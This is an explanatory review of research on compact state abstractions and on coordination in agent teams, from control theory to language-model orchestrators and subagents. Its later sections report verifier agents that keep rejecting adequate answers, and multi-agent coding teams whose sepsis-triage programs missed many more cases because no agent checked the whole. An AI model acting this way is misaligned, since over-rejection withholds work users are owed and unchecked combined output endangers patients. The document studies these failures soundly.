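Agents built on language models usually read the whole record of their earlier actions and observations before each step. The optimal values for such an agent are unknown, so these conditions are hard to apply directly. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, instead test whether the agent still succeeds with a shorter record. A small program updates the record after each action, keeping only what seems useful. A language model proposes changes to this program, and a search procedure keeps the versions that use less text without lowering the success rate by more than a set amount.

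They tested the method on ten families of tasks in two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments. The average amount of text the agent read fell by up to 71% in the first and 57% in the second. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full record, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 5.3.

Chittepu and colleagues do not require the agent to act as it did before, since a task may have several good solutions. They prove that this looser standard never requires a longer record than one based on matching the agent's behaviour. It also provides a different kind of assurance from the theorems of Li, Walsh and Littman. The results apply to one agent on the kinds of tasks tested, and an average can hide failures on rare tasks that depend on a discarded detail. The agent can recover what the program has discarded only by observing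 it again.

### Local problems with outside influences

A simplified state may also leave out other agents. A waiter needs to know when a dish will be ready, but not how the cook prepares it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses this example to introduce *influence-based abstraction*, which replaces everything outside an agent's local problem with a prediction of its effect on that problem.

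In one example, a rover on Mars has to reach a destination. A satellite can help by planning a route, but it may be saving its battery for other rovers. The rover can ignore the satellite's battery and the other rovers if it knows the probability of receiving a route at each step.

This probability can depend on what the rover has already seen. Suppose there is an even chance that the satellite is busy all day and will send nothing. Otherwise, it has a 1/2 chance of sending the route each hour. A route would save the rover five hours of driving. In the first hour, the chance of receiving one is 1/4, so waiting an hour saves 1.25 hours of driving on average. If nothing arrives, the satellite is more likely to be busy, and the chance in the second hour falls to 1/6. Waiting another hour would save only 0.83 hours on average, so the rover should set off. A rover that always used a chance of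 1/4 would keep waiting, possibly forever.

The local problem therefore has to include whatever part of the rover's history helps to predict the outside influence. Let u be the outside events that affect the local problem directly, such as the satellite's decision to send a route, and let D be the relevant history. The agent predicts what will happen next in its local problem by averaging over these events:

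P(next local state | local state, action, D) = Σ over u of P(next local state | local state, action, u) × I(u | D)

I(u | D) is the probability of the outside events u given the history D. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that if D contains everything in the agent's experience that helps predict u, the local problem has exactly the same best policy as the full problem. For the rover, D can simply record whether the route has arrived and, if so, when.

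In other cases the summary is much harder to obtain. In another of their examples, two robots search a house for an object such as a remote control. The first robot needs to predict where the second will be, which may depend on everything the second has seen and done. If a robot has four possible moves and two possible observations at each step, it can have more than a billion different histories after ten steps. Finding the exact probabilities may require working through these histories along with the rest of the house, which is the calculation the local problem was meant to avoid. Oliehoek and colleagues accept that their method does not always save work. It helps mainly when the influence is simple, or when an agent can calculate it once and then solve many versions of its local problem.

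Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, study agents that learn an approximate prediction instead. They derive conditions under which small prediction errors cause only a small loss, and argue that neural networks trained with a standard method suit this task. In their experiments, the estimated prediction error correlated well with the actual loss.

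Even an exact prediction stays correct only while the other agents keep the same policies. If the satellite's operators learn that rovers leave after an hour and start sending routes earlier, the rover has to recalculate. The method also requires the local problem to include everything that affects the agent's own reward, but the problem can leave out the agent's effects on others. McKean's delivery department could predict perfectly how the rest of the firm would affect its trucks and still overlook the part-filled railway cars the trucks leave behind.

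## Subagents that share one goal

An agent that shares its teammates' goal and predicts their actions perfectly can still end up stuck in a poor result with them. Suppose two players each choose High or Low and receive the same payoff as each other.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Choose High | 10 | 0 |
| Choose Low | 0 | 1 |

If both choose Low, neither can gain by switching alone, because a mismatch scores 0. Such a combination is *person-by-person optimal*, which means that no team member can improve the team's result by changing only its own choice. High and High is also person-by-person optimal, and it scores ten times as much.

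Both players have the right objective, since each ranks its options by the team's payoff. They do badly because each takes the other's choice as given. Aumann and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the absent-minded driver, with one driver at two exits instead of two players.

A player who thinks the other will choose High with probability p expects 10p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better once p exceeds 1/11. But after a long history of Low, neither player has a reason to think High is even that likely. The problem would be trivial if they could talk or if someone else chose for both. It is harder in a large team, where nobody may have noticed that a better combination exists.

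### When stability is enough

*The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (Radner, 1959) described teams whose members base decisions on different information about the environment. In 1962 Radner proved that for some of these teams, any person-by-person optimal set of decision rules is also the best the team can do. Apart from technical conditions, his result requires that no member's action affects what another observes, and that the team's payoff is smooth and concave in all the actions together. Concavity means that the payoff halfway between any two combinations of actions is at least the average of their payoffs.

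For example, suppose a firm wants two warehouses to stock 10 units of a part between them. It loses the square of any shortfall or excess, plus the square of the amount in each warehouse. If one warehouse stocks y units, the firm's loss is smallest when the other stocks (10 − y)/2. If both start empty and adjust in turn, the amounts are 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and so on. Both approach 3⅓, which is also the best plan for the firm.

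With smoothness, the gain from a small joint change roughly equals the sum of the gains from each person's part. If nobody can gain alone, the team cannot gain by a small joint change either, and concavity rules out a better combination farther away. Without smoothness, this reasoning fails. Suppose two people lift a table from opposite ends, and the team gains 3 for each centimetre of height at the lower end and loses 1 for each centimetre that either person lifts. If only one person lifts, the lower end stays on the floor and the team loses 1 per centimetre. Leaving the table on the floor is therefore person-by-person optimal, although lifting both ends together would gain 1 per centimetre.

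The High and Low payoffs do not satisfy the concavity condition. If both players independently choose High with the same probability p, their expected payoff is 10p² + (1 − p)². As p rises from 0 to 1, this payoff falls from 1 to 10/11 and then rises to 10.

### Actions that change what others observe

Engineers knew that linear rules are the best way for a single controller with perfect memory to manage a linear system with bell-shaped noise and squared costs. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that this can fail when there are two controllers. An early controller sees a random number x₀, which has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and may change it to x₁. A late controller sees x₁ only through noise with standard deviation 1, and makes a guess, u. The team wants to minimise the average of

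k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − u)²

The first term penalizes changing the number, and the second penalizes guessing wrongly. In the standard example, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. The best linear rules then give a total penalty of 0.96. In one such pair, the early controller multiplies x₀ by 0.958 and the late controller multiplies its reading by the same factor. Alternatively, the early controller can move every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The late controller then guesses 5 or −5 according to the sign of its reading, and it is almost always right because the two values are far apart compared with the noise.

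| Average cost | Late controller multiplies by 0.958 | Late controller guesses 5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early controller multiplies by 0.958 | 0.96 | 10.5 |
| Early controller moves x₀ to 5 or −5 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

The cost rises if only one controller switches, but falls by more than half if both do. Witsenhausen proved that no other change by a single controller would improve on the best linear pair either. The controllers are therefore in the same position as the players who choose Low, even though every cost in the problem is a smooth quadratic function.

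Radner's result does not apply because the early controller's action determines what the late controller sees. Moving the number to 5 or −5 is partly a message to the late controller. The move worsens the result on the early controller's part of the problem and helps only if the late controller can interpret it.

Moving x₀ to one of several values can bring the cost below 0.40. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) used person-by-person optimality to derive two linked equations for the controllers' rules, then solved them numerically. The best pair of linear rules also passes the person-by-person test, so passing it does not prove that a solution is the best one.

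Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when the linear rules are best. If σ is at most 1/2, they are best for every k. For larger σ, they are best only when k is above a threshold, which approaches 2 as σ grows. The standard example has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.98 for that σ. Lu and Li also proved that below the threshold, no formula made of finitely many ordinary operations, such as sums, products and exponentials, can describe the early controller's best rule exactly.

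Teams can sometimes avoid the difficulty by sharing information. Lu and Li cite Ho and Chu's result that linear rules remain best for teams of this kind if the information is *partially nested*, meaning that whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew. In Witsenhausen's problem, the early controller would have to pass on x₀. The late controller could then work out x₁ exactly, and the team could reduce its cost to zero if the early controller left x₀ unchanged.

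### Adding up separate values

A single decision-maker can prevent mismatches by choosing for all the subagents, but it needs the right information from them. Russell and Zimdars proposed one such design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Each subagent has its own reward, and these rewards add up to the overall reward. Each subagent estimates how much of its own reward will follow each action, and an arbitrator adds the estimates and takes the action with the highest total.

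Subagents provide more information by reporting how much they value each action than by recommending one. Suppose one subagent values three actions at 10, 0 and 8, and another values them at 0, 10 and 8. If each only recommended the action it valued most, neither would recommend the third, which has the highest total value, 16.

The values depend on what a subagent assumes will happen next. Under Q-learning, subagent j assumes that its own favourite action will follow:

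Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ max over a′ of Qⱼ(s′, a′) ]

Under a similar method, Sarsa, it uses the action a\* that the arbitrator really takes in the next state:

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a\*) ]

Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy, while separate Q-learning does not. With Q-learning, each subagent judges a step by the best that could follow for that subagent, as the possibilists did with Professor Procrastinate. But the best continuations for different subagents may require different actions, and the arbitrator can take only one at a time, so the sum of their best cases may be impossible to achieve.

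Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can stop an agent from moving. For example, a program in a maze might have one fruit a step to the north, one to the east and one to the west. Each fruit is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The program can stay where it is by walking into a wall to the south. Each fruit has its own subagent, which estimates the fruit's value by assuming that the program will go straight to that fruit after the present step.

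| Action now | Sum of the subagents' values | Most the program can really get |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 2.47 = 2.22 |
| Move to one fruit | 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62 | 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47 |

If the program stays, each subagent expects its fruit on the next step, although the program cannot go in three directions at once. If it moves to one fruit, the other two are two steps away, and the subagents again assume that it can reach both at the same time. The subagents' combined estimate is too high in both cases, but the error is larger for staying, so the program stays, faces the same choice again, and never collects anything.

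Laroche and colleagues placed the fruits one step farther away, but in both versions the program stands still whenever the discount factor is between 0.5 and 1. This can happen even when the subagents' preferences are not evenly balanced. Suppose a program can choose between two goals, worth 1 and 1.2, and reaching either one ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying still seems to be worth 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, which is more than either goal, so the program ignores both.

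The subagents can solve this problem by learning from the actions the arbitrator actually takes. If the program keeps standing still, every subagent learns that staying brings no fruit, and moving then looks better. Laroche and colleagues showed that when all subagents see the full state, the sum of their Sarsa updates for the arbitrator's best action equals the update Q-learning would make for the whole problem.

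Because every subagent needs to see the full state, dividing the problem loses much of its benefit. A subagent that tracks only one fruit and the program's position cannot tell when the program will come for that fruit, because this depends on which other fruits are left. Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions, two ghosts that move at random, and about 10²⁸ states. They gave each fruit position a subagent that saw only the player's position and whether the fruit was there.

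When each subagent assumed that its own favourite actions would be chosen, and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 produced nearly optimal play, because distant fruits then had almost no influence on the player. But when the rewards were noisy, the subagents could no longer detect distant fruits reliably. Subagents that predicted the arbitrator's choices played nearly optimally at 0.9 and coped better with noise. This is encouraging, but good play isn't guaranteed, because these subagents saw only part of the state and had to guess what the arbitrator would do.

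Sometimes no arbitrator can choose for the whole team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes a method that uses the team's shared reward to learn a separate value for each member's actions. These values add up to an estimate of the team's value, and each member can choose the action with the highest value for itself. In a range of two-player tasks, this method worked much better than one central learner or fully independent learners.

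However, a sum of this kind cannot represent the payoffs of High and Low. The values for High and High plus those for Low and Low would have to total 11, but the two mismatches use the same four values and their payoffs total 0. A method that relies on such sums may therefore misjudge choices whose worth depends strongly on what a teammate does.

### Rewarding each member's contribution

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed another way to guide members who choose for themselves. Let G be the team's result. The *difference reward* of member i is

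Dᵢ = G(everyone's choices) − G(everyone's choices without i's contribution)

The last term does not depend on what member i does, so if everyone else's choices stay the same, any change by member i alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. When members improve their own difference rewards one at a time, each improvement therefore also improves the team's result.

Suppose two people search a building where room A contains items worth 10 and room B contains items worth 6. If each person earns the value of what is in the room they search, both will choose room A and the team will find items worth 10. With difference rewards, someone whose partner is already in room A earns nothing for searching it too but earns 6 for searching room B, so they choose room B and the team finds items worth 16.

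Rewarding each member for the whole team's result would also align their interests, but members of a large team would find it hard to learn from that reward. In a team of 100, a member's reward would rise and fall mostly because of the other 99. Subtracting what the team would have achieved without that member removes much of this variation, but someone has to estimate that result for each member, which may require a good model of the task.

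Difference rewards do not help the two players who choose Low. Suppose the team would earn 0 if either player were absent. Each player's difference reward is then 1 − 0 = 1 for Low and 0 − 0 = 0 for High, so each stays with Low. Subtracting a different baseline would not change this, because a member who changes its choice would still see its difference reward change by the same amount as the team's reward. No member can improve a person-by-person optimal combination by changing its choice alone.

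### Correcting local objectives

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) applies a related idea to teams of language-model agents. The agents work on a shared solution, such as a program or a set of robot routes, and each owns one part, or *block*. F(x) is the overall loss of the solution x, so lower is better. L_b is agent b's local objective, which may ignore the other blocks.

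If agent b replaces its block x_b with a new version u, and the other blocks stay as they are, the overall loss changes by

f_b(u) = F(x with u in place of x_b) − F(x)

This quantity resembles a difference reward, but the baseline is the current solution instead of one without the agent's contribution. The *correction* is the part of this change that the local objective leaves out:

R_b(u) = f_b(u) − [L_b(u) − L_b(x_b)]

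Suppose a software module passes its own tests but returns data in a format that another module cannot read. Repairing the format would raise the local loss by 1 and lower the overall loss by 1. Adding a correction of −2 to the local loss for the repair makes the net local change −1, so the repair becomes the better choice locally too. An agent guided only by its local objective would never propose the repair, so checking its proposals against the overall loss would not be enough.

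In each round, the agents search for improvements in parallel while the shared solution stays fixed. A coordinator then evaluates every proposal by the overall loss. It cannot accept every proposal that lowers the loss, because two changes that each lower it from 2 to 1 alone may raise it to 3 together, as when two robots take the same shortcut and collide. In the basic method, the coordinator sorts the blocks into groups of blocks that cannot interfere with one another, and accepts the improvements from the group with the largest total gain.

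Ilin and Richtárik proved a limit on the *gap*, the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. After K rounds, the expected gap is at most

(1 − α)^K × initial gap + (B/α) × [1 − (1 − α)^K], where α = μq/κ

Here q is the share of the available improvement that each agent's search is guaranteed to find on average, and κ is the number of groups. B measures the errors in the corrections, and is zero if they are exact. The constant μ must be small enough that the best improvements available to the agents separately always add up to at least μ times the remaining gap. With μ = 0.43, q = 0.66 and κ = 3, which are close to the values measured in one of the experiments, α is about 0.095. With exact corrections, each round would remove at least about 9.5% of the remaining gap on average.

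The condition on μ excludes cases like Low and Low. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new version of an interface. The loss is 1 if both keep the old version, 2 if only one changes, and 0 if both change. When both have the old version, neither agent can reduce the loss by changing alone, so μ would have to be zero, and even perfect corrections would not help. With finitely many solutions, a positive μ exists exactly when every person-by-person optimal solution is also globally optimal. Radner proved this property for a class of teams, whereas Ilin and Richtárik have to assume it. They suggest that agents can escape such solutions by searching several blocks together or by accepting a temporary increase in loss.

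### Routing robots

To test the method, Ilin and Richtárik had language models plan routes for nine robots on a grid of 256 squares with walls. The loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and a large penalty for any robot that did not arrive. Three agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, planned three robots each, and each agent's local objective covered only its own robots. When the coordinator found a collision with another agent's robot, the correction was to report the pair and let the agent see the other robot's route from then on.

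In one run, two robots belonging to different agents kept trying to swap squares at the same moment. One agent moved its robot to another route of the same length. Its local loss did not change, but the overall loss fell from 244 to 144, the lowest possible on that map.

The table compares this team with other arrangements on two maps. A run is safe if every robot arrives and none collide.

| Arrangement | Safe runs | Average final gap, map 1 | Average final gap, map 2 |
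|---|---|---|---|
| One agent plans all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Three such agents in parallel, best answer kept | 37 of 40 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Team with corrections | 40 of 40 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 | 181.4 |

The team without corrections failed mainly because its agents ignored one another's robots. On the first map, all nine robots arrived in every run, and the average gap would have been only 3.1 without the collision penalties. In 6 of those 10 runs, every agent reached the best possible value of its local objective, so none had a reason to change anything and the collisions remained.

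The comparison with single agents is less one-sided. On the second map, a few bad runs made the averages too uncertain to show a clear difference, although the team's median gap was significantly lower. Three single agents running in parallel were also faster, with a median search time of about four and a half minutes, compared with seven for the team.

The basic method wasted much of the team's work. Any two robots might collide, so the coordinator accepted only one agent's proposal per round, even when others would have helped. In a second version, the coordinator checked every combination of proposals and accepted the best one, which cut the average search time by about 30%. When the coordinator instead merged all proposals without checking, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map.

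Ilin and Richtárik found six final plans from the basic method that no agent could improve alone, but these did little harm, since all were within 3 of the lowest possible loss. This is good evidence that corrections help in this routing task, but it covers only two maps and one model. Such plans could be much further from the best one in tasks where several agents have to change an interface together.

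### When corrections are worth their cost

More searching does not make up for a bad correction. In an artificial problem with six blocks, Ilin and Richtárik added errors of a fixed size to exact corrections. Small errors did no harm because they did not change which options looked best. Errors of size 1 left an average gap of 3.08, and errors of size 2 left a gap of 30. Searching four times as long in each round made almost no difference.

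Obtaining accurate corrections also takes time. Another experiment used the SQLite database and replaced the language models with an ordinary program. To answer a query that connects two groups of records, the database can start from either group, and the faster choice depends on how many connections each group has. The program could count these connections in advance or learn them from the queries it had already run.

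When a few slow groups recurred in a series of 48 queries, learning along the way took 4.92 milliseconds in total and counting in advance took 7.53. When slow groups were common but rarely recurred, learning took 1.64 times as long as counting. An agent that rarely meets the same interaction twice gains little from learning about it through mistakes and does better to measure its effects before choosing.

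## Subgoals and subagents in language-model systems

Ilin and Richtárik wrote their routing agents' local objectives themselves, and a program could compute what each objective omitted. In many systems built on language models, one model writes another's local objective as a few lines of instructions, and nobody calculates what those instructions omit.

The *orchestrator* is the model that reads the user's request, divides the work and gives each part, with written instructions, to a *subagent*, usually a separate run of a language model. Each subagent has its own *context*, the text that a model can see at one time. This context includes the subagent's instructions and whatever it looks up, but not the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the other subagents' reasoning. When a subagent finishes, it sends back a message, often a short summary, and may leave files in a shared folder.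 The orchestrator combines the results or sends further instructions.

Separate contexts let subagents work at the same time without reading text irrelevant to their parts. But a team has to compress the overall picture into messages, which unavoidably loses information, while a single agent can consult everything it has seen so far. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a coordination tax.

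### Four places where the objective can get lost

Suppose the traveller choosing between flights A and B tells an orchestrator, early in a long conversation, that they want to catch the last train. The orchestrator later asks a subagent to find a flight. The system can fail to account for the train at four points.

| Where | What goes wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The orchestrator asks for the cheapest flight | Asking for the cheapest way to get home |
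| Context | The subagent cannot see the message about the train | Access to the conversation |
| Stopping rule | The subagent stops at the first fare under $250 and never finds flight B | Asking for every flight that evening |
| Summary | The subagent reports "flight A, $200" without the landing time | Reporting the landing time |

The subagent does not need information about the train if it returns enough detail about the flights. Given both flights with their fares and landing times, the orchestrator can add the hotel bill to flight A's fare and choose B, just as the upper level of a robot's hierarchy can add the distance beyond each exit. But returning everything it found would fill the orchestrator's context, so the subagent has to leave things out. To do that well, it needs information about how the orchestrator will use the answer.

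### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents had the same tools, and each team had about as many rounds of reasoning in total as the single agent. In one kind of team, an orchestrator directed the subagents and combined their findings. In another, agents worked without communicating, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the other two kinds, agents could message each other directly, and one of these also had an orchestrator.

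| Tasks | Single agent's score | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Each team's members worked on the same task for the same user, so conflicting goals do not explain the losses. The records of individual runs suggest a simpler reason. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effects on its operations. None needed the others' findings, and the orchestrator combined the results at the end.

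In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to craft an item by taking the right steps in the right order. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The team used much of its limited budget on messages.

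Kim and colleagues rate the financial tasks 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1, so complexity cannot explain why teams did so well on one and so badly on the other. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems to matter more. The single agent's ability matters too, since teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%.

These patterns are useful as rough guidance. The statistical model behind them correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of Kim and colleagues' held-out configurations, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. The software and command-line results rest on 20 tasks per configuration. Losses on tasks like the Minecraft ones may also be smaller if a team has a larger budget than a single agent.

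Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and orchestrated teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks the teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

### Dividing a task where few steps depend on each other

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly which tasks are easy to divide. It treats the record of a task as a network of steps. A later step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one from the agent's record would make the later action noticeably worse. A *bridge* is a dependency whose removal would split the network into two unconnected parts. The steps on one side of a bridge need only a single result from the other side, so an orchestrator can give those steps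 to a subagent and pass on just that result.

Suppose a task has ten steps and each adds a page to the record. An agent that rereads all earlier pages before every step reads 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 pages. Suppose also that the only link between the first five steps and the last five is that step 6 needs the result of step 5. If two agents take five steps each, each agent reads 10 pages of its own record, and the second also reads the page from step 5 at each of its steps, which brings the total down to 25 pages.

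Yuan and colleagues proved that splitting a task at a bridge never increases the total amount of reading if the dependencies are known in advance. In practice, an orchestrator has to guess the dependencies before the work is done. The proof also covers only the amount of reading, so dividing the task could still produce a worse result.

One of their cases shows the effect of a wrong guess. The agents had to compile the video game Doom for a MIPS processor and run it in a simulator. The right build settings depended on how the simulator arranged its memory, but the team's plan left out this dependency. One agent kept adjusting settings that were not causing the problem. Another kept rebuilding and testing the game, waiting for a version that worked. Neither could stop repeating these steps without the missing information.

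Yuan and colleagues' method, SAIGE, creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents look up each other's results when they need them. The table compares it with a single agent and three earlier team methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Tasks | Single agent | Earlier team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
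| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday assignments | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

Results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were much the same, except that the single agent beat every team method on both kinds of coding task. Yuan and colleagues explain this by noting that a step in a coding task often depends on the results of several others, some of them much earlier, whereas most steps in an everyday assignment depend only on the one just before. They show this contrast step by step for just one record of each kind, so the explanation is plausible but not yet well tested.

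The best number of agents also fits the explanation, since the everyday assignments had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into about four parts. SAIGE scored 62.5 with up to two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six, and the team of six read almost twice as much text as the team of four. Allowing subagents to create their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4, and a third level lowered it to 63.2. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher efficient size, about eight agents, for teams that build applications, but it measures how much text each agent uses, not the quality of the result.

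The clearest evidence that missing context hurts performance comes from a test in which Yuan and colleagues stopped agents from looking up each other's results. The four-agent score on everyday assignments fell from 71.8 to 66.2.

An agent that keeps all its work in one context can lose track of what remains as its record grows longer. On the research reports and everyday assignments, this made single agents more likely than teams to stop before the work was complete. On the coding tasks, teams were more likely to get stuck because their agents were waiting for one another.

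### Vague subgoals and wrong ones

An orchestrator can fail by giving too little detail in its instructions or by requesting the wrong thing. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) compares these failures in TextCraft, a simplified text version of Minecraft. Its agents are networks with about 11 million parameters in all, far smaller than a language model. A "manager" network proposes subgoals, such as having six birch planks, and an "employee" network carries them out. A language model contributes only once, before training, by writing a program that picks out subgoals from example games.

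| Subgoals | Games in which the agent made the target item |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 58% |
| Chosen by the language model's program | 56% |
| None | 28% |
| Chosen by the program, with a quarter of item names swapped | 9% |
| Chosen by the program, with all item names swapped | 2% |

The program's subgoals were vaguer than the handwritten ones. For a game about making a trapdoor, the handwritten subgoals listed everything the agent should be holding after each stage, while the program's subgoals were one log, then six planks, then one trapdoor. This vagueness lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points. Removing the quantities as well lowered it further.

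Wrong subgoals did far more harm. With a quarter of the names swapped, the agent succeeded about a third as often as it did with no subgoals. The employee's training rewarded it only for reaching subgoals, not for obtaining the manager's target item, so it had no incentive to ignore a bad subgoal. It reached 29% of the swapped subgoals, so some of the loss came from pursuing things it could not get, and some from getting things that weren't needed.

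Correct subgoals are not enough if the employee is unreliable. When Lu and colleagues gave the employee a fixed list of achievable subgoals, it made the target item in only 24% of games, because one failure could leave it in a situation it had never encountered. A manager trained on the final result learned to propose subgoals that this employee could manage, which raised success to 58%. This training in effect applied the actualist view of the Professor Procrastinate case, that the value of a request depends on what the other party will actually do.

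### Goal drift

An agent may also neglect an objective that is still available to it. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) define *goal drift* as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the task it was meant to serve. They credit the idea to *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 technical report by Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway, Henning Bartsch and Marius Hobbhahn. They trace the older idea of work as a series of temporary subgoals to a 1958 book by James March and Herbert Simon.

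In one of their examples, an agent has to identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search, for a film, finds her, but it then searches for the same film three more times. Each repeat is a sensible way to learn about the film, but the agent already has what it needs from it.

In a team of agents, drift can come from an agent's role. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that repeatedly rejects answers that are already good enough. This sends the searchers back to work and sometimes turns a success into a failure. The verifier shares the searchers' overall goal but gives too much weight to its own job of approving only answers that are beyond doubt.

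Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the current answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Another round of searching would raise the chance to 92% but subtract 0.05 from the payoff. A verifier whose only objective is correctness will reject the current answer, but the system as a whole would do better to accept it, because 0.90 is more than 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87.

### Steering an agent while it works

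Shen and colleagues address this problem with a second model that monitors the agent. After each step, it makes a quick yes-or-no judgment of whether intervening now could change the outcome much. If it intervenes, it reasons at greater length and writes the agent a short note about its next action. The quick judgment takes about 0.3 seconds and the note about 30 seconds.

To train the supervisor, they returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried four different notes at each point, and let the agent continue twice after each note. They compared the final results with those of runs continued from the same point without a note, so the supervisor learned from estimates of the continuation value with and without its help.

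They tested it on seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Without a supervisor, the agent scored 42.7. The same supervisor model could also write a plan at the start or check the answer at the end.

| Supervisor's job | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
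| Write a plan at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Check the answer at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Steer during the work | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained steering supervisor raised the score by 6.66 points and wrote roughly one note per question. The untrained checker made the agent worse, which is consistent with it rejecting adequate answers.

Shen and colleagues also tried steering on a team of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser working on the same question. The supervisor could attach a note to a message between agents or return the message to its sender for revision. When it could intervene at every handover, the trained supervisor raised the team's score from 42.5 to 47.8. An untrained one lowered the score to 35.3 and increased the number of turns the agents took from 9.2 to 24.1. Adding a supervisor that can reject work may therefore bring back the problem it was meant to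 solve.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent it supervised, and its instructions encouraged it to suggest exact search queries, so some notes may simply have helped the agent answer the question. That seems especially likely at the highest rate of intervention, where the gain for a single agent reached 17.11 points. The comparison with planning and checking partly reduces this doubt, because all three used the same supervisor model and training method. But Shen and colleagues measured answer quality, not how often agents drifted.

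### Nobody in charge of the whole

Agents can also do their own parts properly while nobody checks the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams whose members shared a goal and ran on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders, who could not message each other. The researchers compared each team's program with one written by a single agent.

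In the first task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how to balance them.

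Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A model with a small gap on this task could have a larger one on another. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

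Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. A coder responsible for one module may never run the complete program on patient data. A coder who does run it and finds missed cases may decide the fault is in someone else's module. Users often want a coder to stay within its assigned task, but this leaves no one responsible for how the modules work together.

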